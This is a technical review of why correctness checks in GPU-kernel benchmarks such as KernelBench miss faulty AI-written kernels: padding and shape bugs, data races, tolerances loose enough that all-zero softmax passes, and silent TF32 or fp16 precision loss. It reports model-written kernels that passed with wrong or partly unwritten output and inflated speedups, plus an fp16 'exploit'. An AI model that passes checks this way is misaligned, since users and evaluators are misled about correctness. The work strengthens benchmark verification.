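Long rows can have the same problem. At a width of 1,025, the next power of two is 2,048, which leaves 1,023 empty slots. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true total is about 1,761 and the fillers add 1,023, so every output is about 37% too low. But each output is only about 0.001, so a loose absolute tolerance could still hide the error.

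Martínez and Sorensen's textbook kernel has a similar fault. It rounds the number of blocks down instead of up, which leaves part of some outputs unwritten. When the array's length is a multiple of the block size, rounding down and rounding up give the same number, so the faulty kernel works correctly. Du and colleagues found that such faults escape KernelBench's check more often than simple arithmetic mistakes, because the official sizes divide evenly into blocks. Martínez and Sorensen note that the benchmark's first task, multiplying two square matrices, tests only matrices of size 4,096, a power of two.

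*KernelBench-Verified* changes the input values in its hidden tests but deliberately keeps the shapes the same. Its developers, like KernelBench's, consider tuning to a known shape a legitimate way to gain speed. They do not consider it legitimate to rely on the range of the input values.

This is a good argument when a benchmark's tasks fix the shape, but an engineer who reuses the kernel in a model with different shapes still needs it to reject sizes it can't handle. Veit's contract for an attention kernel includes this requirement.

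Tests can also fail to vary settings other than size. Vu and Tan found a log-softmax kernel in the FlagGems library that always normalizes along an array's last dimension, even when the caller specifies a different one. Tests that use only the last dimension won't catch this bug, whatever the array's size.

### Fuzzing across shapes and formats

In June 2026, Sarkar examined whether fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs, would catch faults that fixed-shape checks miss. The study used 15 correct kernels and 9 in which Sarkar had planted faults, including softmax kernels with padding errors. The fuzzer chose compatible array sizes for each test from lists that mixed round numbers with awkward ones, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. It tried fp32 and fp16 and compared each result with a double-precision calculation rounded to the same format.

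In about 1,440 test cases, the fuzzer flagged all nine faulty kernels and none of the correct ones. The softmax kernel that padded with 0 failed 13 of 30 cases. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty attention kernel, repeated the test on five types of GPU, and got the same verdicts on each.

This perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Sarkar classifies six of the nine faults as showing up at essentially every shape. For example, one GELU kernel leaves out a factor of one half and so returns twice the correct value. Sarkar also modelled the faults on documented mistakes by language models rather than taking them from real generated kernels, so the study doesn't measure how common they are.

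Sarkar reports that a standard fixed-shape check accepted even this kernel. Sarkar blames testing only one shape with a loose absolute tolerance, but does not give the tolerance. For an input of 1, the kernel returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, an error that KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01 would easily catch. The study therefore probably overstates how much ordinary checks miss. Its evidence about shapes comes mainly from the softmax kernels.

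A companion study tests the choice of inputs more directly. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven ways of generating inputs on 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels, with eight runs per kernel. Five of them differ in sizes or values:

| Sizes and values | Runs of faulty kernels caught | Runs of correct kernels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sizes, ordinary values | 57 of 80 | 0 of 128 |
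| Row widths 128, 256 and 512 only, ordinary values | 51 of 80 | 0 of 128 |
| Row widths 1, 3 and 7 only, ordinary values | 62 of 80 | 0 of 128 |
| Mixed sizes, 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 75 of 80 | 93 of 128 |
| Mixed sizes, extreme values | 79 of 80 | 120 of 128 |

The test missed both softmax padding faults in every run when it used only round widths. It caught one of them in all eight runs and the other in five when it used widths of 1, 3 and 7. The overall catch rate fell much less, from 71% with mixed sizes to 64% with round ones, because most of the planted faults don't depend on the width.

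Small sizes can also hide faults. The test caught the faulty attention kernel in half of its runs with mixed sizes, but in only a quarter of its runs with small ones. That kernel does not divide by the square root of D, the length of the vectors it compares. The omission makes no difference when D is 1 and matters more as D grows. A test therefore needs both awkward sizes and ordinary ones.

With extreme values as inputs, the test could hardly distinguish good kernels from bad. It rejected 99% of faulty runs, the highest catch rate, but also 94% of correct ones. Sarkar traces the false rejects to a rule that failed any output containing NaN, even when the reference returned NaN for the same input.

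### Memory the test doesn't control or inspect

A kernel's result can depend on what was in memory before it started. Vu and Tan describe a kernel in the Triton-distributed library that computes a sum. Each block of threads adds its partial total to a single output cell, but the code never sets that cell to zero after reserving memory for it. If the cell already holds 5, the result is 5 too high. Such memory often contains zeros during testing, so the kernel passes. No choice of input values would expose the fault, because the error depends only on the cell's initial value.

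A kernel can also return the right output while overwriting other memory. In the flash-linear-attention library, Vu and Tan found a kernel whose blocks each write 4,096 results, even when the output has only 64 elements. Those 64 match the reference. The other 4,032 writes go past the end of the array and overwrite whatever is stored there, possibly another kernel's data. A test that compares only the output array doesn't check that memory.

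### Data races and missing barriers

The threads in a block exchange data through a small, fast shared memory. Suppose a block of 64 threads, which is two warps of 32, adds 64 numbers. Each thread copies one number into shared memory, and one thread in the first warp then adds them all up. Nothing guarantees that the second warp has finished copying when the adding starts. If it hasn't, the adding thread reads whatever was in those positions before, and the sum is wrong.

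To prevent this, the programmer puts a barrier between the two steps by calling __syncthreads() in CUDA. Every thread in the block waits there until all the others arrive. Without the barrier, the kernel has a data race, meaning that two threads access the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and their order isn't guaranteed.

A kernel with a race condition can give the right answer in every test. On an idle GPU, the warps of a small block start almost together and run at a similar pace, so the copying usually finishes before the adding begins. Du and colleagues note that small workloads with evenly divided sizes rarely trigger the wrong order. Other work on the GPU, a different chip or a new compiler version can change this timing.

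The sampling formula still applies to repeated runs if p is the chance of the wrong order in one run. But p depends on the conditions, and a value near zero on a quiet test machine is weak evidence that p is also low on a busy server.

Even when a race produces a wrong value during a test, random inputs can hide it. Du and colleagues give the example of batch normalization, in which groups of threads each summarize part of the data before the kernel combines their results. If all the data are random numbers between 0 and 1, every group's average is close to 0.5. A thread that reads an old or incomplete result then gets nearly the right number, and the error stays within the test's tolerance. Using very different values for different groups would expose the fault.

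Martínez and Sorensen removed a barrier from a softmax kernel, and KernelBench still accepted it. The tolerance on that task is so loose that badly wrong outputs also pass, which weakens this as evidence that the tests miss timing bugs. NVIDIA's Racecheck tool, which monitors accesses to shared memory while a kernel runs but doesn't cover the GPU's main memory, flagged the resulting race. It also reported races in NVIDIA's own matrix-multiplication kernels, though Martínez and Sorensen suspect those reports were false alarms.

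Synchronization faults are not rare in AI-written kernels. Biberstein and colleagues found 600 faulty kernels in a collection that had passed KernelBench's check, and 220 of them had such faults. In 80 of these, the code assumes that the threads of a warp run in lockstep, which newer NVIDIA chips do not guarantee. NVIDIA's checking tools reported a problem in all 220, so running these tools alongside the ordinary comparison would have caught every one.

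The trusted reference can contain races too. *SentryWard* (2026), which presents a tool for proving properties of GPU kernels, reports a race in PyTorch 2.8.0's gradient code for a classification loss. One thread writes the gradient for the correct class while another may be rescaling the same entry, so the result depends on which acts first. PyTorch's developers independently fixed this in version 2.9.0 by adding a barrier.

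One way to look for races is to run a kernel repeatedly on the same input and reject it if the output changes. *RESOLVE* (2026) uses this test as part of a larger system and points out that it can reveal a missing barrier. KernelBench draws new values for each trial, so it never makes this comparison.

A data race and a changing output can each occur without the other, though. Threads that add to a shared total through atomic operations, which the hardware completes one at a time, don't race in the usual sense, but the output can still vary. *RESOLVE* would reject such a kernel even if the small variation were acceptable. Its developers consider this a minor drawback because only one of the 100 kernels in their test set uses atomic addition on floating-point numbers.

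*LARK* (2026) gives an example of a race that never affects the output. In a softmax kernel from llm.c, a small program for training language models, a thread reads a cell that another thread may be writing at the same time, then discards the value. Comparing outputs cannot detect this race. *LARK*'s proof system rejects the kernel because it requires that no two threads conflict over a memory location, even if the program never uses the value.

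### Why harsher inputs can reject correct kernels

Larger and more varied inputs would expose many of these faults, but past a certain size they also make correct kernels fail. Du and colleagues found that a correct fp32 kernel summing 4,096 terms exceeded the tolerance of 0.01 when they mixed positive and negative inputs and scaled them by 300. The kernel stayed within the tolerance on much larger inputs if they all had the same sign.

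The difference comes from cancellation. Rounding errors grow with the size of the running total. If all the terms are positive, the final output grows too, and so does the relative part of the tolerance. If the signs are mixed, a running total may reach 100,000 before later terms bring it back near zero. Neighbouring fp32 numbers are about 0.008 apart at 100,000, so a few rounding steps there can shift the result by more than 0.01. The tolerance is still only about 0.01 because the final output is small, so two correct kernels that add in different orders can disagree by more than the test allows.

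Du and colleagues discard any test input on which a known correct kernel fails. They also rebuilt a fuzzer from Sarkar's description, without this safeguard, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. That number may not fairly measure Sarkar's own tool. The rebuilt fuzzer drew values whose sizes ranged over a factor of a million, whereas the default setting in Sarkar's companion study draws them evenly between −10 and 10. Du and colleagues write that no code was available, but Sarkar's paper links to a public repository.

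Unusual inputs can hide faults as well. If an array is mostly zeros, a kernel that reads from the wrong position will usually get another zero and return the right answer. Du and colleagues tested thousands of mutants, which are copies of correct kernels with one small fault deliberately added, and found 90 that only dense random inputs could expose. Test suites therefore need dense random inputs as well as unusual ones.

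Testers can easily choose inputs that are too harsh without noticing. In an early version of their audit, Du and colleagues had to guess how *KernelBench-Verified* generates its large inputs, and they multiplied normal random numbers by 10,000. Correct kernels failed, which made the benchmark's test look faulty. The actual factor was 3, and correct kernels did not fail at that size.

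## Tolerances wide enough to accept wrong answers

Even when a fault changes the output on the test inputs, the kernel passes if the change is smaller than the tolerance. On some tasks the correct outputs are smaller than the tolerance, so a kernel can pass without computing anything.

### A softmax that returns only zeros

KernelBench's softmax task has 4,096 rows of 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1. The exponential of each number is at least 1 and less than e (about 2.72). Softmax divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which is at least 393,216, so every correct output is less than 0.000007. A kernel that returns zero everywhere is wrong by less than that, so it passes whether the absolute tolerance is 0.01 or 0.0001. Du and colleagues point this out for the 0.01 tolerance, and Martínez and Sorensen prove it for 0.0001.

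A typical row reaches the limit sooner. The average of eˣ for x between 0 and 1 is e − 1, or about 1.72, so a long row has a total of about 1.72N. Its largest output is about 2.72/(1.72N) = 1.58/N. Zeros begin to pass when that largest output equals the absolute tolerance. The relative tolerance changes the result by 1% at most.

| Absolute tolerance | Where it applies | Row length at which zeros typically begin to pass | Row length at which they always pass |
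|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Original KernelBench; fp16 and bf16 in later versions | about 160 | 272 |
| 0.001 | KernelBench-Verified, fp32 | about 1,600 | 2,719 |
| 0.0001 | Later KernelBench, fp32 | about 16,000 | 27,183 |
| 0.00001 | Default of PyTorch's assert_close | about 160,000 | 271,829 |

Even PyTorch's default tolerances would accept all zeros on the KernelBench task. The relative tolerance is very tight, but the absolute tolerance alone is larger than every correct output.

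At this row length, larger inputs, for example between 0 and 10, would not stop zeros from passing, although Martínez and Sorensen write that they would. The largest output would typically be about 10/N, or 0.000025, a quarter of the tighter tolerance. Shortening the rows would be more effective than enlarging the inputs, which would have to range from 0 to about 40. The hidden tests in *KernelBench-Verified* don't catch zeros either. They multiply the official inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, which leaves the largest softmax output below 0.00001, while the tolerance is 0.001.

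The error matters even though each element is off by very little, because the outputs of a softmax row should add up to 1 and here they add up to 0. The tolerance is also much wider than rounding requires. Neighbouring fp32 numbers near 0.0000025 are about 2 × 10⁻¹³ apart, so a tolerance of 0.0001 spans more than 400 million of them.

### Kernels that passed this way

KernelBench accepted three faulty softmax kernels that Martínez and Sorensen tested at the 0.0001 tolerance. One was the kernel with a missing barrier, another left half of its outputs unwritten, and the third stored every value one place too far to the right. At the official size, all the correct outputs lie between roughly 0.0000015 and 0.000004, so shifting them by one place changes each output by far less than the tolerance. When the researchers reran the last two kernels on a smaller matrix, the largest errors were 0.00077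 and 0.00065, which would fail at 0.0001 but still pass at 0.001.

Language models also produce such kernels without anyone planting a fault. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) describes two softmax kernels that passed KernelBench's check at a tolerance of 0.01. The first kernel split each row into 384 chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately. Every chunk added up to 1, so the row added up to 384 and each output was about 384 times too large. The outputs were still only about 0.001, so the errors were well within the tolerance. The kernel scored a speedup of 1.74, and for two days the researchers considered it their best result.

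The second kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283x speedup. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it only because that speed would require moving data faster than any GPU can. KernelBench's separate screen for cheating checks for calls to ready-made libraries, and neither kernel made any. The shortcuts appeared in ordinary sampling, where the models had no training reward to gain from them.

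A generated kernel at the start-up Wafer also passed its test with wrong output. Running on an AMD chip, it read and wrote uninitialized memory and returned garbage in 0.02 milliseconds. The task ended in a softmax over 16,384 classes, where a typical correct value is about 0.00006. That is far below the test's tolerance of 0.001, so the garbage passed. Again, people noticed the error because of the impossible speed. A wrong kernel with a believable speedup attracts much less attention.

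Agarwal and colleagues then checked the first 60 tasks of Level 1 and found four on which a kernel could pass by returning zeros:

| Task | Largest correct output | Why outputs are small | Zeros pass at 0.0001 | Zeros pass at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0000040 | Each row of 393,216 values adds up to 1 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius normalization | 0.000040 | Divides by the root of the sum of all squares in the array | yes | yes |
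| Minimum | 0.0036 | Keeps the smallest of many numbers between 0 and 1 | no | yes |
| L2 normalization | 0.0068 | Divides by the root of the sum of squares in each row | no | yes |

Such a task is easy to create by accident. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 tasks based on recommendation systems, and in the first draft the largest output of one task was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance. After they increased the random starting values, the largest output of every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

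KernelBench's developers knew of problems with outputs before these studies. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from METR, an organization that studies AI capabilities, re-evaluated models on the benchmark. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, METR filtered out 43 tasks using quality criteria that included the range of the outputs. The softmax task in v0.1 nevertheless accepts zeros.

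On three other tasks, the correct output is always zero. One Level 2 task, for example, takes the largest value in each row and subtracts the mean of that single value, which gives zero. The GELU that follows leaves it at zero. GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for all three tasks that return zeros without doing the computation, with recorded speedups of 34x to 235x. No tolerance could reject these kernels, because they are mathematically correct, so *KernelBench-Verified* dropped the tasks.

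### How the allowed error depends on the output

Dividing the allowed difference, atol + rtol × |output|, by the size of the output gives the largest relative error that can pass:

atol / |output| + rtol

With the absolute and relative tolerances both set to 0.01, an output can be off by about 1% when the correct value is 100, by 2% when it is 1, and by 101% when it is 0.01. For correct values smaller than that, an output of zero always passes. Du and colleagues calculated that the largest undetectable relative error for softmax at this tolerance is 39% at a row length of 64 and 250,000% at a row length of 393,216. At the longer length, even the largest outputs could be about 2,500 times too big.

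A test can catch the same fault if the output gives the same information on a different scale. Log-softmax returns the logarithm of each softmax output. For a row of 393,216 numbers, these logarithms are around −13, and the tolerance of 0.01 allows a difference of about 0.14. The chunked kernel's error, a factor of 384, would appear as a difference of nearly 6. When Du and colleagues planted faults in both kinds of kernel, the tolerance hid 28 of them in softmax and only 9 in log-softmax, although the two kernels have almost the same structure.

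A single tolerance can be too loose for one task and too tight for another. With a tolerance of 0.0001, KernelBench accepts a softmax that returns only zeros but rejects the textbook matrix-vector kernel because of rounding errors. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the looseness by measuring the error of the whole array relative to its overall magnitude. An output of all zeros then has an error of 100%, however small the correct values are.

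### Mistakes that disappear in an average

An output of ordinary size can also hide a large mistake if it combines many values. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a kernel for hinge loss, a measure of how badly predictions match their targets. The task has a table of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions between 0 and 1, and each column has a target of either +1 or −1. For each prediction p with target t, the program computes 1 − pt and replaces negative results with zero. It then averages all the results into one number.

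Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that looks up each target by the row's number instead of the column's, so about half of the predictions get the wrong target. The kernel still passed all the hidden tests and ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. It passed because this kernel and a correct one both use every target exactly 32,768 times and multiply it by random predictions that average one half. On the official inputs, their average results typically differ by only about 0.00001, so even a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept the kernel.

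The mistake matters when predictions depend on their targets, as real predictions do. Suppose half the targets are +1, and every prediction is 1 in those columns and 0 in the others. The correct loss is 0.5, but the faulty kernel returns 1.

A test that compares only averaged values can miss a fault that comparing the individual values would expose. *Beyond atol and rtol* reports two faults planted in a cross-entropy kernel. The paper's checker missed both when the kernel returned the mean loss, but caught them when it returned one loss per row.

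### How developers set tolerances

Developers pick most tolerances by hand, and they loosen them more often than they tighten them. *Beyond atol and rtol* examines the full histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries up to October 2026. An automated search found 125 changes to test code that appeared to loosen a tolerance and 70 that appeared to tighten one. A check of 40 from each group confirmed 35 of the loosenings and 25 of the tightenings. Corrected for the search's errors, the estimated ratio is about 2.5 loosenings for every tightening.

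The count doesn't show how many of the loosenings were justified, but people have more reason to loosen tolerances than to tighten them. When a tolerance is too tight, a test fails and somebody has to deal with it, often by raising the tolerance. Nobody has a reason to look at one that is too loose, because it causes no failure.

The Liger library's bf16 test for one kind of network layer has an absolute tolerance of 10,000, so an element whose correct value is 5,000 could come out as −5,000 and pass. How serious this is depends on the size of the layer's outputs, since 10,000 would be modest for outputs in the tens of millions. AMD's aiter library used an absolute tolerance of 100 in some tests, and a proposal on its issue tracker would replace the number with a formula.

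In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a test with a loose tolerance missed a bug. The affected kernels process sequences in chunks of fixed size. When a sequence with a saved starting state began partway through a long enough chunk, the kernel read from the wrong memory position and corrupted the output. For most chunk sizes, the test set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5, so an output of zero passed whenever the correct value was between −1 and 1. The developers fixed the bug in August 2025 and cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01. A second fault in the same code remained until a later release.

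The original test probably missed the bug mainly because it checked too little, not because its tolerances were too wide. When *Beyond atol and rtol* reran the faulty kernel on its own inputs, the original test's tolerances caught the bug in 75 of 80 runs. But the original test compared only one channel of one part of the output, so tighter tolerances would not have helped with the rest, and it never tried bf16 with several sequences packed together.

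### The case for loose tolerances

Developers who loosen a tolerance often have a good reason. Correct kernels add numbers in different orders, and PyTorch's documentation warns that its own backends may use different algorithms and different precision for running totals. *Beyond atol and rtol* measures what happens when a test leaves too little room for this. It applies fixed tolerances to correct kernels from Liger and vLLM, and to copies with small planted faults:

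| Tolerance | Correct Liger runs rejected | Faulty Liger kernels caught | Correct vLLM runs rejected | Faulty vLLM kernels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's defaults | 24% | 40 of 53 | 100% | 0 of 44 |
| 0.01 for both | 0.2% | 26 of 53 | 42% | 31 of 44 |

A faulty kernel counts as caught only if the correct version passes on the same input. PyTorch's default tolerances reject every correct vLLM run, so by this measure they catch no faulty kernels. Many of these rejections happen because the low-precision PyTorch reference is less accurate than the kernel. A more accurate reference would remove some of them without changing the tolerance.

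The tolerance a correct kernel needs depends on the input. One paper simulates correct kernels for the backward pass of RMSNorm. To pass every time, these kernels need a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs, but 0.125 on rows whose values are almost all close to zero, where dividing by the root mean square magnifies rounding errors. A tolerance that covers both cases is 20 times as loose as ordinary inputs require.

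Careful tuning doesn't resolve this conflict. The paper reports results for 400 ways of setting tolerances for the Liger kernels, including separate values for each operation and output. The settings that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of inputs caught no more than 31 of the 53 faulty kernels. The settings that caught 50 rejected at least 12% of correct runs on the main inputs. The paper uses these results to support its own method, which computes a separate error limit for each input, but the comparison is reasonably fair to fixed tolerances because it reports the best of the 400 settings, chosen after the results were known.

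### What happens when a benchmark tightens its tolerance

Du and colleagues found that tightening the fp32 tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the share of planted faults that KernelBench-Verified's tests detect by 4.5 percentage points. The benchmark's additional input values contributed 4.0 points.

A further tenfold cut has a much larger effect on how models score. *KernelBench-Verified* gives pass rates for seven models at both settings. On Level 1 they are:

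| Model | Passed at 0.001 | Passed at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% |

The choice of tolerance changes the models' ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro is sixth at a tolerance of 0.001 and ties for first at 0.0001. The choice also changes how fast the kernels appear to be. GPT-5.5's passing Level 1 kernels average 0.90 times PyTorch's speed at the looser tolerance and 1.25 times at the stricter one. The average rises only because the stricter test excludes many of the slow kernels.

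*KernelBench-Verified* defends a tolerance of 0.001 by saying that the stricter setting rejects correct kernels for large reductions, such as layer normalization, batch normalization and softmax. This can't be right for softmax, because an output of all zeros passes that task even at 0.0001, so a correct kernel would not fail over a rounding error.

The paper's estimate of rounding error is also too high. It puts the expected error of a reduction over a million numbers at 0.00012, just above the strict tolerance, but uses a rounding unit twice the correct size for fp32. The correct unit gives 0.00006, which is within the tolerance. The paper adds that several reductions in a row could bring the error to 0.0006. That is plausible for a whole network, but GPT-5.5's pass rate fell much more on Level 1, which consists of single operations, than on Levels 2 and 3.

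Reductions probably caused some of the rejections, as they did for Martínez and Sorensen's textbook kernel. But the five AI-written matrix kernels that failed because of TF32 would have needed tolerances between 0.00073 and 0.00092 to pass, and all five passed once the researchers switched them to full fp32 multiplication. A tolerance of 0.001 is therefore just loose enough to accept TF32 results on these tasks. Rejecting such a kernel is a mistake only if the task allowed lower precision.

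## Silent reductions in numerical precision

The five matrix kernels that failed because of TF32 had correct logic, but they did part of the arithmetic in a shorter number format than the reference, which made them faster and slightly less accurate. This speedup doesn't require a better algorithm and often takes only a one-word code change. An ordinary correctness test can detect the lower precision only through larger rounding errors.

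### Why shorter formats run faster

NVIDIA's chips contain tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices at once, while the ordinary units work on one element at a time. Tensor cores take shorter number formats such as TF32, fp16 and bf16. *KernelBench-Verified* reports that TF32 makes matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast as fp32 on the ordinary units when arithmetic is the bottleneck, and that tensor cores run twice as fast in bf16 as in TF32.

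Shorter formats also reduce memory traffic. An fp16 number takes two bytes instead of four, so a kernel limited by memory speed can move twice as many numbers per second. But KernelBench supplies its inputs in fp32, so the kernel must still read all four bytes of each input at least once. Using fp16 saves traffic only on intermediate arrays that the kernel writes to memory and reads back.

Both changes are easy to try. One PyTorch setting turns on TF32 for all matrix multiplications, and changing one variable's type switches a running total from fp32 to fp16. Fusing several operations, by contrast, requires writing a new kernel.

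### Where a kernel can lose precision

| Step | What the kernel does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Converts fp32 inputs to fp16 or bf16 | Error of up to 0.05% per number in fp16, 0.4% in bf16 |
| Products | Multiplies in TF32 and adds in fp32 | Error of up to 0.1% per factor if the hardware drops the extra bits |
| Running totals | Adds in fp16 | Error grows with the number of terms, and the total can stop growing |
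| Results | Stores them in fp16, then converts back to fp32 | Error of up to 0.05%, and infinity for numbers too large for fp16 |
| Math functions | Uses a fast exponential or division, or a simpler formula | Varies by function and input |

Du and colleagues planted most of these kinds of fault in correct kernels. One fault replaces the exact formula for GELU with a common tanh-based approximation, which they estimate changes the result by about 0.1%. KernelBench's official check missed 78.6% of the precision faults, a much higher share than for any other kind of fault.

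A kernel can compute everything in fp16 and convert the answer to fp32 at the end, so checking the data type of the returned array doesn't detect the reduced precision.

### Storing a result through fp16

Suppose a kernel computes each output in fp32, stores it in an fp16 array and later converts it back. Rounding to 11 significand bits changes a number by at most 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.00049) of its value. (Below about 0.00006 the relative error can be larger, but the absolute error is negligible.) KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01 is about 20 times that bound, so rounding alone can't cause a failure there or at the 0.001 tolerance used by *KernelBench-Verified*.

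At a tolerance of 0.0001, the rounding error of an output y can exceed the limit only if

0.00049 × |y| > 0.0001 + 0.0001 × |y|

which requires |y| to be above about 0.26. In practice it has to be above 0.5, because the spacing of fp16 numbers changes only at powers of two. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the largest rounding error is 0.000122, while the test allows at least 0.000125. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.300049 and passes. An output of 0.7 becomes 0.700195, an error of 0.000195 when only 0.00017 is allowed, so it fails. If a task's outputs all stay below 0.5, as in a softmax over long rows, the test can't detect this rounding at all.

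Large outputs cause a more serious problem because they can overflow fp16. The largest finite fp16 number is 65,504, so the outputs of around 262,000 in KernelBench's matrix-vector task would all become infinite, and the kernel would fail at any tolerance.

Du and colleagues found that the official check missed 169 of 183 mutants (92%) that pass a value through fp16. They counted only mutants that fail on at least one valid input at a tolerance of 0.01. Rounding the final output can't cause such a failure, so probably either a value exceeded the fp16 limit or a later step magnified the rounding error. Many of the 169 are therefore more than slightly inaccurate, and would probably return infinity on large enough inputs.

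### A running total that stops growing

If a kernel adds 4,096 ones in sequence and keeps the total in fp16, the result is 2,048. With 11 significand bits, fp16 can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only every second one above that. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which is exactly halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. The hardware resolves ties by choosing the number whose last significand bit is zero, here 2,048, so the total stays there and the remaining ones are lost in the same way. In bf16 the total would stick at 256.

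Splitting the sum can prevent this. If 32 threads each add 128 ones and the kernel combines their totals in pairs, fp16 represents every intermediate total exactly and the result is 4,096. The effect of the same change of format can therefore depend on how a kernel groups its additions.

Random test inputs can also hide the fault. When the inputs lie between 0 and 1, a sequential fp16 total still can't exceed 2,048, because no input is large enough to round the total up to the next fp16 number. But 4,096 such inputs add up to about 2,048, so the result is usually within about 1% of the right answer. With 16,384 inputs, the right answer is about 8,192, and the kernel returns a quarter of that.

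Shah and Shrestha's verifier includes a test that gives the kernel fp16 inputs and checks whether it keeps its running total in fp32. In their audit, 13.8% of the accepted kernels did not. When they calibrated the test, a total kept in fp16 exceeded the 2% error limit only in sums of 2,048 or more terms, so a test with shorter rows would have missed the reduced precision.

### TF32 as Triton's default

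A model can also lower precision without writing any conversion. Triton's matrix-multiply function, tl.dot, uses TF32 for fp32 inputs by default on NVIDIA's Ampere and later chips, though it keeps the running total in fp32.

This default explains the five failures that Martínez and Sorensen found at a tolerance of 0.0001, because the kernels called tl.dot without specifying a precision. The fix was to add one argument, input_precision="ieee", which requests full fp32 multiplication. The researchers report that this change makes multiplication significantly slower.

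The size of the errors suggests that the hardware cuts off the bits TF32 doesn't use, although Martínez and Sorensen describe the step as rounding. Rounding to the nearest number makes some factors too large and others too small, so the errors mostly cancel in a long sum. With rounding, the largest errors for 4,096 products of random numbers between 0 and 1 would be around 0.003%, within the 0.01% allowed.

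If the hardware cuts off the bits, every factor shrinks or stays the same. For random numbers between 0 and 1, the average loss is about 0.033% per factor and 0.065% per product, and summing more products doesn't reduce it. The five kernels needed tolerances between 0.073% and 0.092%, close to this prediction.

### Is undisclosed TF32 a fault?

The reduction is arguably a fault because the task's arrays are fp32 and the PyTorch reference multiplies matrices in full fp32 unless the user turns on TF32. A user who has not changed that setting and installs the Triton kernel loses 13 of the 24 significand bits in every factor, with no warning. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an NVIDIA benchmark for AI-written kernels, reports a similar exploit in which the kernel solves an fp32 problem in fp16 and converts the result back.

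The opposing argument is that KernelBench never specified a precision for the arithmetic. An fp32 array determines how numbers are stored, but not how they are multiplied. The benchmark's original tolerance was deliberately set to allow precision changes, and PyTorch's own convolutions use TF32 by default. Martínez and Sorensen agree with this argument, calling the TF32 kernels' numerical contract "equally defensible" and the kernels no buggier than the fp32 versions.

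As with mishandled NaNs, whether reduced precision should count as a failure depends on how the verdict will be used. A benchmark that doesn't specify a precision shouldn't penalize a model for using Triton's default. Many neural networks tolerate TF32 well, but an engineer who installs the kernel can't decide whether to accept the lower precision without being told about it.

The speedup of a TF32 kernel over an fp32 reference is misleading on either view, because the user might get most of it by changing one PyTorch setting.

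### Giving the reference TF32 as well

*KernelBench-Verified* therefore turns on TF32 for the PyTorch reference and recalculates the speedups. It also runs a separate experiment with the reference and the inputs in bf16, where both sides can use tensor cores by default. These are GPT-5.5's average speedups on Level 2, the tasks that combine several operations:

| Reference | Tests | Speed relative to PyTorch |
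|---|---|---|
| fp32 | Standard | 1.67 |
| fp32 with TF32 on | Standard | 0.88 |
| fp32 with TF32 on | Hidden inputs added | 0.85 |
| bf16 | Hidden inputs added | 1.63 |

The TF32 reference accounts for about 96% of the fall from 1.67 to 0.85. The effect is smaller on Level 1, where many tasks contain no matrix multiplication or convolution. Turning on TF32 at least halved the measured speedup of one or more models on 59 of the 250 tasks overall.

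This doesn't show that GPT-5.5's kernels were fast because of TF32. The protocol appears to replace only the reference's running time, so a generated program that calls NVIDIA's matrix library without turning on TF32 would still multiply in full fp32 but be compared with a reference that uses TF32. According to the paper itself, the correction penalizes models that use the library.

One of the paper's examples seems to have this problem. The task is a matrix multiplication followed by four smaller steps. GPT-5.5 used the library for the multiplication and fused the other steps. Its program ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed against the TF32 reference but 1.70 times in bf16. A multiplication in full fp32 would explain the difference much better than the paper's explanation, which is that fusion saves too little time to matter when the multiplication takes most of the time. A small saving should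 leave the program about as fast as PyTorch, but by the paper's estimate PyTorch takes 0.95 milliseconds, so the generated program must take about 4.5.

Most of GPT-5.5's speed probably didn't depend on TF32. Its speedup was almost the same with fp32 on both sides (1.67) as with bf16 on both (1.63). A tighter tolerance of 0.0001 rejected all five of Martínez and Sorensen's TF32 kernels, but GPT-5.5 still passed 96.9% of Level 2 tasks at that tolerance, and its average speed fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. Some TF32 kernels may have passed because their outputs were small.

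The result still matters to users who accept TF32 precision, because they have no use for a kernel that is slower than PyTorch with TF32 enabled. But it doesn't measure how much accuracy the kernels lost. A fair test of the models' skill would run the kernels and the PyTorch baseline at the same precision, as in the bf16 experiment.

In that experiment, the prompt included an added note that the kernels should be optimized for bf16. GPT-5.5's pass rate on Level 2 fell from 99% to 84.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 94.8% to 38.1%. The paper concludes that models find precision-aware kernels harder to write. However, some of the rejected kernels may have been more accurate than the bf16 reference, as Liger's normalization kernel was.

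### How benchmarks state or check precision

Tightening the tolerance is the simplest way to limit precision loss, but the tolerance must still allow for rounding in the formats the benchmark is meant to permit. *The FM Agent* (2025) evaluates an AI system on KernelBench with a tolerance of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The new value is about a tenth of fp16's machine epsilon (the gap between 1 and the next larger number, about 0.00098), although the paper says that the two match and that the tolerance therefore still supports mixed precision. At 0.0001, a kernel that stores its results in fp16 will usually fail if many of its outputs are above 0.5.

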